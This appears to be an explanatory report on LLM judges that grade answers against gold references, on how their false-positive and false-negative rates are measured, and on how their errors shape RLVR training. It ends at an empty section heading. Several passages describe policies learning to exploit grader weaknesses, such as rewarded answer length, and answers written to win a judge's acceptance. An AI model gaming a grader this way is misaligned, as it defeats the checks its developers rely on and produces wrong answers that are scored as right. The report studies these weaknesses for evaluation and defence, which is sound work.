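# Grading against gold answers: reference-guided judges, hybrid verifiers and how trained models exploit them

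## What a gold answer does for a judge, and how judging errors are counted

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other language models, both to score benchmarks and to supply the reward in training. In mathematics, science and factual questions, where an answer is right or wrong, they can often give the grader the correct answer along with the response. This correct answer is called the gold answer or reference answer, and a language model that uses it to grade is a reference-guided judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described this method early on, as a remedy for GPT-4 accepting wrong answers to simple mathematics problems.

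### The grading task

A grader takes a question, a response and, where one exists, a gold answer, and returns a verdict of accept or reject. Some graders return a probability instead, which their users turn into a verdict by setting a threshold. The response normally consists of some working and a final answer. In most set-ups only the final answer counts, so a response that reaches the right number by a faulty argument passes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, point out that counting only the final answer is a choice. A designer who wanted valid reasoning would have to count the same response as wrongly accepted.

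*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), for example, uses the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna as a judge. The model is told to act as a strict grader of exam answers, and is then given the question, the reference answer, the full response and the final answer extracted from that response. It must decide whether the final answer is correct and equivalent to the reference. In mathematics, it grades only the problems whose reference answer is a description in words, which no matching program can check.

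Three kinds of grader do this work. A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the gold answer. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for the task. A trained verifier is a language model fine-tuned for grading. A rule-based checker cannot run without a gold answer. A prompted judge can, but the quality of its verdict depends heavily on whether it has one.

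### Solving or comparing

Suppose a question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in four tosses of a fair coin, and the response is "0.375". A judge with the gold answer, 3/8, only has to divide 3 by 8, while a judge without it must work out the probability or accept the response unchecked.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this into a small model. A judge without the gold answer forms an answer of its own, which is right with probability *c*, and accepts the response if the two agree. Suppose there are *k* possible answers and the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong ones. Then it accepts a right response with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The chance that it scores a random right response above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, comes to

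$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}.$$

This equals one half when *c* = 1/*k*, which is no better than a coin toss. On a four-option question, a judge that can solve the problem 70% of the time accepts 70% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones, for a value of 0.8. A judge that solves it 25% of the time has a value of 0.5, so its grades don't help separate right responses from wrong ones.

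The formula overestimates judges because it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the respondent's. Two models trained on similar text often reach the same wrong answer, and the judge then marks the response correct. If this happens at least as often as the judge gets the answer right, its verdicts are no better than chance, however far *c* lies above 1/*k*. The formula can also underestimate judges, because checking is sometimes much easier than solving, for instance when wrong units or a violated boundary condition show that an answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model. In their measurements, judges separated right from wrong answers no better than chance on research mathematics, but well enough to be useful on factual questions and graduate-level science.

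*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that judges grade by solving the problem themselves. It had fourteen open models and GPT-4o grade responses without references, and examined the reasoning they wrote before their verdicts. The models tended to produce their own solution and compare the response with it. On hard problems that solution was often wrong, and such a mistake accompanied 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. Newer models have overtaken these, but grading without a reference still depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the grading of legal answers, summarises earlier findings that judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves.

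If a gold answer lets a judge compare instead of solve, the judge's own ability should matter much less. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports roughly this effect. When judges had the official answer and marking criteria, the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. With both removed, scores rose, reliability collapsed, and the effort a judge spent began to matter again. Comparing can still be difficult, since equal expressions can look different, but it is easier than solving.

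### Leniency

A judge can give a wrong verdict even on a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when they posed it separately but graded wrongly when it was shown the candidate answers, because something in those answers influenced its verdict.

Such errors can go either way, but judges without references often lean towards leniency, meaning that they accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. A judge with no gold answer has only its own attempt and the response to go on, and the response is written to support its own conclusion. If a wrong solution is coherent, the judge has no surface grounds to reject it.

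Judges miss more wrong solutions when a stronger model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model contradicted itself, whereas the strong one would miss a case early on and then carry the mistake consistently to the end.

That comparison changes the wrong answers along with the prose around them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated the two by keeping each candidate answer fixed and presenting it with or without a supporting explanation. They gave fourteen judges questions about images and no reference answers. On average, the judges rejected only 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation. A plain justification lowered that rate by 12.7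 percentage points and a step-by-step rationale by 13.8. Rejections of *right* answers also fell, by 10.7 and 11.6 points, so the judges became more lenient overall but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong. An explanation borrowed from a different question made all fourteen stricter, which suggests that the leniency comes from support for the particular answer and not from the mere presence of text. Two of the fourteen, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with supporting explanations than without. It is unclear whether the effect is the same size for written mathematics, though the results with Qwen2.5-72B show an effect in the same direction.

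Overall accuracy in that experiment dropped by less than two points, because the extra right answers accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. In general, accuracy is a poor way to detect leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs. Their accuracies ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but their leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. To see which way a grader errs, one has to count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately.

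### Counting the errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose a policy (the model being graded) gives 1,000 responses, 600 of them right, and a grader judges them as follows.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 60 | 630 |
| Rejected | 30 | 340 | 370 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

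The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, 60 of 400, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 30 of 600, or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 570 of 630, or about 90%. Recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, 570 of 600, or 95%, which is one minus the false negative rate. Accuracy is the share of all answers that it grades correctly, 910 of 1,000, or 91%.

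Zhou and colleagues report a "true negative rate" and Cai and colleagues a "correct rejection rate". Both terms mean the share of wrong solutions that a judge rejects, which is one minus the false positive rate. A judge that rejects 17% of wrong solutions therefore has a false positive rate of 83%.

The table also provides a measure of leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge that reaches the correct verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability *P*₊ whatever the answer. The judge is lenient if *P*₊ is above one half. The grader in the table behaves like one that judges properly 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%, with a *P*₊ of 0.75. That yields 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% false positives and 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% false negatives.

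Papers divide judging errors by different totals, which can badly mislead readers. The 60 false positives are 15% of the wrong answers but only 6% of all responses, and papers report both kinds of figure as error rates. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on answers to legal questions with those of human raters and gives each combination of verdicts as a share of all answers. Wrong answers that the judge accepted make up 0.9% of the total, but only 28% of the answers were wrong, so the false positive rate is 3.2%. Right answers that it rejected make up 10.8% of the total and 15% of the right answers, so this judge was strict.

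Sometimes error counts can't be converted into a false positive rate because the number of wrong answers isn't known. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 5 lenient and 66 strict errors among 624 answers that a judge compared with references. The lenient errors are 0.8% of all the answers, but the false positive rate would be a little over 1% if 400 of the answers were wrong and 10% if 50 were.

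Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the answers are right, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. If the grader in the table keeps both its error rates on a harder set of questions, where the policy gets only 100 of 1,000 right, it accepts 95 right answers and 135 wrong ones. Its precision falls from 90% to 41%.

### When the verdict is a reward

On a benchmark, the grader in the table would report a score of 63% when the true score is 60%. This error is modest and can be corrected afterwards with a better grader, but when the grader is used in training, its verdicts also change the model.

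Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for a recipe in which a check of the answer replaces a learned model of human preference. With the most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), one round goes like this:

1. The policy samples a group of responses to the same question, say eight.
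2. The grader gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it does not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the policy so that responses above the average become more probable and those below it less so.

The quantity that governs the adjustment is the advantage. For response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ in a group of *G*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon},$$

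where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the grader accepts two of eight responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two accepted responses each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six others about −0.6. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

If a question is too hard for the policy and all eight responses are wrong, a correct grader rejects them all and every advantage is zero. If the grader accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4, though they are no more wrong than it is. The false positive alone then determines what the policy learns from that question. The formula uses only the grader's verdicts, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note.

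In the formula, a false negative has an equal and opposite effect to a false positive. If the grader rejects one of eight right responses, that response gets −2.6. In training, the effect is milder as long as the grader accepts some other way of giving the right answer, because the policy can switch to that. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and if the policy then produces that answer more often, the grader rewards it more often too.

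How far this goes depends on what the policy can carry from one question to the next. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for declining. One of the judges, which had no answer key, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers at its default setting, many of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B trained with that judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key, because it had never learned to decline. The specific wrong answers it learned mostly didn't carry over to new questions. To test this, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary fixed rule with no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's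 wrong answers on the training questions and 35–36% on new ones, the latter being the rate expected by chance.

The *form* of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also gave long answers to new questions. A false positive is exploitable if it depends on a feature of the response, such as length, that the policy can learn to produce on any question. Exploitable errors do much more damage in training than their rate on a fixed test set would suggest. Random errors mostly weaken the learning signal.

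The reward curve alone cannot reveal such an error, because the grader that makes the error also assigns the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore plots the training reward, from the grader used in training, alongside an oracle reward, from a more trusted grader (GPT-4o in this case) that scores the same responses. When the training reward rises while the oracle reward stalls or falls, the training grader is rewarding the policy for wrong answers.

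## How much a reference answer reduces wrongly accepted answers

### The MT-Bench experiment

Zheng and colleagues measured this effect early on in a very small experiment. They had GPT-4 compare answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, for a total of 20 judgments. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct, which happened in 14 of the 20 with the default prompt.

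Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a chain-of-thought prompt that told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading, which reduced failures to 6. But GPT-4 could still see the two answers while solving, and in many cases its working contained exactly the same mistake as theirs. For the second, they had GPT-4 solve the problem independently, then put its answer into the grading prompt as a reference. That left 3 failures, down from the original failure rate of 70% to 15%.

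The reference in this experiment was GPT-4's own answer rather than an answer key, so it contained nothing the judge couldn't have produced alone. Grading improved because GPT-4 worked out its answer before the answers it was grading could influence it. A judge that cannot solve the problem has little to gain from this procedure, and it may grade worse if it trusts its own wrong answer.

The counts are also too small to rank the two remedies. If the 20 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 5% to 36% for the reference and 15% to 52% for chain of thought. The real uncertainty is larger because each question appears twice.

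*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores answers against known solutions, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could do the scoring without them. Its error rate on competition mathematics and logic puzzles was far too high to be usable, though the paper notes that a prompt written for hard mathematics might have done better. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models that had answered a question wrongly still graded answers to it accurately once they had a reference. Both papers tested models that are now old, but they suggest that a reference that the judge did not write itself could help most where GPT-4's own answers would have been useless.

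### Why agreement is not a false positive rate

Much of the later evidence comes as agreement between a judge and human experts. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which the judge and the experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each one's overall acceptance rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

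The grader in the previous section's worked example accepted 60 of 400 wrong answers and rejected 30 of 600 right ones, so it agreed with the truth on 91% of responses. It accepted 63% of all responses, and 60% of all responses were right, so chance agreement is 0.63 × 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.40 = 0.526. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.526)/(1 − 0.526) = 0.81.

If the grader instead accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 60 right ones, kappa is still 0.81, but the false positive rate halves from 15% to 7.5%. Kappa treats the two kinds of error almost alike, so it cannot show whether a judge is lenient or strict.

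Kappa also depends on how many responses are right. If the original grader keeps both its error rates but only 100 of the 1,000 responses are right, its kappa drops from 0.81 to 0.51. A lower kappa on hard questions can therefore mean that the judge grades them worse, or merely that fewer responses were right.

### References written by experts

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested references that came from people. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with complete worked solutions, spending roughly an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. The annotators were told to grade the whole solution strictly and fail a response if any part was wrong. The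 analysis left out the 14% of responses on which they reached no clear verdict.

MT-Bench came with GPT-4-written references for its 40 questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them and found that 15 were faulty. Some gave a wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The ten mathematics questions in the original experiment may well have had some of these faulty references. Krumdick and colleagues corrected all 40 references before using them.

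Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the responses with different references in its prompt, and the majority of five verdicts was the final grade. The next table pools the five judges. It covers only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, because the comparison includes GPT-4o's own human-verified solutions.

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with human experts |
|---|---|
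| Human-written solution | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's solution, confirmed by humans | 0.61 |
| Solution to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written solution altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

Each value has an uncertainty of 0.06 to 0.08, so the human solutions were at best slightly better than the confirmed GPT-4o ones. Who wrote the reference mattered much less than whether it was correct. In practice this is useful, because checking a model's solution takes less work than writing one. The solution to a different question left agreement about where it was with none. (The paper's separate values for two subsets of these questions are both below 0.50, so that figure may be a misprint.)

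The altered solutions kept the style of the originals but reached a different answer. They lowered agreement by 0.25, slightly more than the human solutions raised it. Most of the drop came from judges rejecting right answers because they didn't match the reference. The false positive rate stayed low because a wrong response doesn't match the reference either, unless it makes the same mistake. Judges occasionally identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. Lee (2026) reports that judges' scores become unreliable when a reference contradicts what the judge would otherwise treat as correct.

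Krumdick and colleagues also knew from the human marks which questions each judge had answered correctly as a candidate, and split the results accordingly. These are the kappas when the judge graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
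| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that the judges could not answer, their average kappa was 0.12 with no reference, 0.15 with their own answer as the reference and 0.65 with a human reference. On questions they could answer, the human reference raised the average less, from 0.42 to 0.59. With human references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could agree with the experts better than GPT-4o did without human references.

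GPT-4o's kappa with a human reference is higher on the questions it could not answer (0.81) than on those it could (0.59). This doesn't mean it grades the first set better, because kappa depends on the share of responses that are right, and that share differs between the two sets.

The experiment also had a pairwise version, in which the judge picked the correct one of two responses. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. On the questions it could not answer, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.83 with human references. Giving the judge its own answers, which had reduced GPT-4's failures on easy mathematics, therefore seems to do harm on questions the judge cannot answer, though the uncertainty on each of the two low figures, 0.16 and 0.30, is nearly 0.1. The pairwise kappas don't measure leniency,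 because one of the two responses was always correct.

When Krumdick and colleagues had judges grade single responses, human references lowered both the false positive and false negative rates. With every type of reference, judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, and the difference was largest when the judge had its own reference or none. If a model makes the same mistake in its response and its reference, the two will match.

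### Error rates with and without the key

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) gives the most direct figures on wrongly accepted answers. Its 755 questions concern a type of solar cell and have numerical or otherwise checkable answers, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. A program computes the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment. The open model Qwen3-14B answered every question in six set-ups with different access to the literature, producing 4,530 answers of a few sentences each, of which 20.4% were right.

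Three judges graded the final claim in each answer, not a worked solution, under three conditions. In one, they saw the correct value and a rule for how close an answer had to be, such as within 5% for a median. In another, they saw the passages the answering system had retrieved and any database queries it had run. In the last, they saw only the question and the answer.

| Judge | Shown to the judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
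|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| | Question only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| | Question only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.25 |
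| | Question only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |

Giving the judges the correct answer almost eliminated false positives for the strong judge and reduced them by about three quarters for the two small, weak ones. The judges were still not interchangeable, in contrast to the results of *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, because the small ones accepted more than one wrong answer in ten even with the correct answer. They had to find a value in a few sentences, compare it with another value and apply a tolerance, and apparently they often failed at this.

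The table also includes a real example of the problem with kappa. Claude Opus 5.5 without the key and Qwen3-14B with it accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers (11.1% and 10.3%), but their kappas were 0.56 and 0.67. Claude's kappa was lower because of the right answers it rejected.

Four fifths of the answers were wrong, so even a moderate false positive rate makes a large share of the accepted answers wrong. About 42% of the answers that Qwen3-8B accepted with the key in view were wrong, and roughly the same share of rewarded responses would be wrong if it supplied the reward in training on questions this hard. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was under 1% with the key and about 38% without it.

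Without the correct answer, the judges' errors also depended on which system had produced the answer. The system with database access was right 52.6% of the time, more than any other, but Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, compared with between 6% and 11% for the systems that only retrieved text. When Claude could see the database queries and their results, it caught some programming mistakes, such as a mean where the question had asked for a median, and accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%. The two small judges accepted 67.9% and 91.3% of the wrong answers from the system with no access to the literature, and ranked it first of the six, although its true accuracy was 4.2%.

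Retrieved passages helped Claude so little because they seldom contained the information it needed. A set of at most eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. The passages also helped little on simpler questions about a single paper, where Claude accepted 35.0% of wrong answers without them and 30.0% with them. A paper on solar cells reports many devices, so a value in the text may belong to a different device from the one in the question.

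These questions are close to a worst case for grading without a reference, since no judge could know the answers from memory. The benefit of a reference should be smaller on easier material. Qwen3-14B also graded its own answers, which may have made it more lenient when it had no reference. The wrong answers were all ordinary mistakes, and none came from a system that had learned to write answers this judge would accept. Judges wrongly accept some answers written to win acceptance even when they have the reference.

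### Which errors a reference removes

Without the reference answer, Han and colleagues' strongest judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected right answers more often (30.7%) than it accepted wrong ones (11.1%). *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar but more extreme pattern for short answers to factual questions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded one right and one invented answer to each of 500 questions. The judge always saw the question and, depending on the condition, a passage of background knowledge or the reference answer.

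The paper reports balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted. It was 0.645 with neither the passage nor the reference, 0.852 with the passage and 0.919 with the reference. Two further runs with the reference gave 0.922 and 0.920. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0.044 with the reference, but its false positives are right answers that the judge flags as wrong, which this report calls false negatives.

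The figures for wrong answers look rather different once they stand separately:

| Shown besides the question | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 17% | 54% |
| Background passage | 15% | 15% |
| Reference answer | 12% | 4% |

The 17% is calculated from the balanced accuracy and the 54%. About nine tenths of the improvement in balanced accuracy, from 0.645 to 0.919, came from the judge rejecting fewer right answers. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by only about five percentage points.

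Kumar and colleagues warn that part of the gain arises because a right answer to these questions simply repeats the reference, so the judge can hardly fail to recognise it. They consider it fairer to compare how often the judge rejects wrong answers, which was only slightly more often with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%). The passage helped the judge much more than the retrieved papers helped Claude in the solar cell study, presumably because one passage was enough to answer each question.

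The 54% is surprisingly high, and it fell to 20% when the judge saw only the answer, without the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and treat it as a gold answer. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation remains a guess.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tended to credit wrong answers when the prompt contained no reference. They tested judges on open-ended responses in three languages, first checking what each judge knew about the task and then varying whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human marks on a subset of the responses.

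The 85% is a maximum over settings and counts changed verdicts, so it is not a false positive rate. But it does show that a judge can be close to useless on a task without any visible sign. Before grading without references, Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with and without them to see how many verdicts change.

Without a reference, the two small models in the solar cell study and the judges that Kranti and Vajjala tested were lenient, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards rejecting answers. These results therefore don't support a general rule that judges without references are lenient. A reference improved the verdicts in all of these cases, but how much it reduced false positives depended on how many there had been without it.

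### Prompts and judges that share a reference

Judges given the same reference answer can still differ in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* gave ten models the gold answers and had them grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. The models graded with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and judged only whether each answer was correct.

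The leniency rate, which fell from 81.3% to 52.4% with the long prompt, is the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, not the share of wrong answers it accepts. The average judge graded 96.5% of the answers correctly, so it made about 21 errors in 600. With the basic prompt, about 17 of these would be false positives and 4 false negatives. With the long prompt, they would be split about evenly. The extra instructions thus led to about six fewer wrongly accepted answers and about six more wrongly rejected ones.

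The long prompt contained detailed rules for classifying answers, a step-by-step procedure and more examples than the short one. It made nine of the ten models stricter. Reasoning effort did not noticeably affect accuracy or leniency.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. At least 90% of the judge designs, but not all, agreed on 124 answers. On these, every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b was a false negative, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false positive. Gemini 3.7 Flash was very lenient throughout, possibly because a model from the same company had written the answers.

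Since accuracy hardly changed, the paper recommends short prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, along with a separate check on leniency. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the long prompt looks better for a training reward, where false positives do more harm. The comparison included no training runs to test this.

The reported accuracies are probably too high. Where at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an answer, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, and they settled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the judges accepted the same wrong answer, the researchers counted their verdicts as correct. The study can therefore compare the judges with one another, but it can't measure how often nearly all of them make the same mistake.

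When a judge only has to choose between two responses, a reference seems to reduce the differences in accuracy between models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast "decision models" on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is correct. With a reference, eleven of them reached an accuracy of 90.3% to 93.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus. Choosing is easier than grading a single response because the judge only needs to see which response is closer to the reference. The small judges in the solar cell study had to grade single responses.

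### Final answers and whole solutions

Most of these experiments tested whether a final answer was right, which requires only the correct answer as a reference. Krumdick and colleagues graded whole solutions, and their references also included the working. One of their questions shows what the working adds. A company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of March in both 2024 and 2025. The task is to show how the lease affects the accounts for 2023.

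The reference solution spreads the $21,000 total over two years, or $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that annual amount, or $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so the solution also records $4,875 as an expense the company still owes. A judge given only the $7,875 figure could easily accept a response that calculates the expense correctly but omits the amount owed. The full solution shows that the answer must include the amount owed. It also lets the judge find the step where a response goes wrong, which matters when one wrong part is supposed to fail the whole response.

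A full solution has more places for mistakes than a final answer alone. Some of the 15 faulty MT-Bench references had a correct final answer but invalid reasoning. They would have little effect on a judge that compares only final answers, but they could mislead one that checks the steps.

Problems also usually have more than one good solution, and a judge may reject a valid one because it differs from the reference. Kumar and colleagues saw something like this with news summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways. A judge that had the original article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences, and this rose to 70% when it also had a correct summary written by a person. Apparently it treated anything the reference summary left out as unsupported. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports a similar loss on a test of following precise instructions, where one of its models reached 28% accuracy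 with a reference and 50% with a checklist of requirements.

Mathematical solutions fall between these cases because the answer is fixed but the route to it is not. Krumdick and colleagues' judges did well with full solutions, so the risk of rejecting a valid solution that takes a different route may be small when the prompt asks only for correctness. None of these studies gave the same judge the same responses with both a bare answer and a full solution, so it is still unknown how many false positives the worked steps remove and how many valid solutions they cause a judge to reject.

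## When the reference is wrong, incomplete or disbelieved

The judges in the previous section mostly had correct references and mostly followed them. But some gold answers are wrong, and others cover only one of several right answers. A judge may also overrule a reference that contradicts what it learned in training.

### When the judge disbelieves the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that they have reason to think is false. The researchers took questions with short factual answers from four datasets and swapped each correct reference for a wrong one. In a random swap, the wrong reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. In a plausible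 swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept a plausible answer only if none of their thirteen judges judged it correct.

Each question came with two responses, one giving the original answer and the other the swapped one. The judges graded both responses against the original reference and then against the swapped one. A verdict counted as accurate if it agreed with the reference in the prompt, even when that reference was wrong. For example, when the reference was "Lehmann", a judge had to accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

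Random swaps reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 97.6% to 64.2% on general knowledge questions (the NQ-Open dataset) and from 96.0% to 36.2% on science questions (SciQ). GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Plausible swaps had a much smaller effect, lowering Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by only 3.5 points on NQ-Open. Mistakes in real answer keys are probably more like the plausible swaps, so the largest drops overstate the practical problem.

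The next table shows how five of the judges graded the two kinds of response on NQ-Open after a swap. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in every column.

| Judge | Random swap: accepts swapped answer | Random swap: rejects original answer | Plausible swap: accepts swapped answer | Plausible swap: rejects original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% | 71.2% | 96.6% |
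| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 74.1% | 98.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74.9% | 64.6% | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 83.6% | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 97.0% |

When the reference was randomly swapped, GPT-4o rejected most responses, whether or not they matched it. It rejected 73% of those that repeated the false reference, apparently because they conflicted with what it had learned in training, and 92% of the factually correct ones, which didn't match the reference. Qwen 2.5 72B relied more often on what it had learned and accepted 35% of the factually correct responses.

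To test whether the judges' own beliefs caused these failures, Lee and colleagues took the questions that a judge had answered wrongly by itself and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the difference in accuracy between original and swapped references almost vanished. This suggests that judges could follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer.

On these questions the judge disagreed with the original, correct reference, yet followed it about as well as it followed its own answer. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge overrule a reference. It probably takes a strong belief, or a reference as absurd as the random ones. Some of the conflicts in this test were also mild. In one case, "secularism" replaced "separationism". Strength of belief would also explain why swaps caused larger drops on facts that never change than on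 facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Prompt instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely on the reference alone reduced its accuracy loss from random swaps on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 40.3 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ, although it reduced the losses from plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned an accurate verdict into an inaccurate one, and in every case the judge had relied on its own knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with "Bing Russell" as the swapped reference. The judge identified the reference as wrong, named Shere Khan and rejected the response that matched the reference.

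The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did better than the standard ones. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the standard version of the 30B model lost 28.9 points and the reasoning version lost 7.2.

A judge that overrules its reference avoids an error if the reference is wrong. If the reference is right, the judge is too strict, rejecting correct answers that match the reference, and may also be too lenient, accepting wrong answers that match its own belief. In the table, GPT-4o mostly fails by being too strict, while the few failures of GPT-5 and the Qwen reasoning model mostly come from being too lenient. This leniency could be harmful in training if the policy shares the judge's misconception, because the judge might then reward a wrong answer despite having the correct one.

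### When the judge defers to a wrong reference

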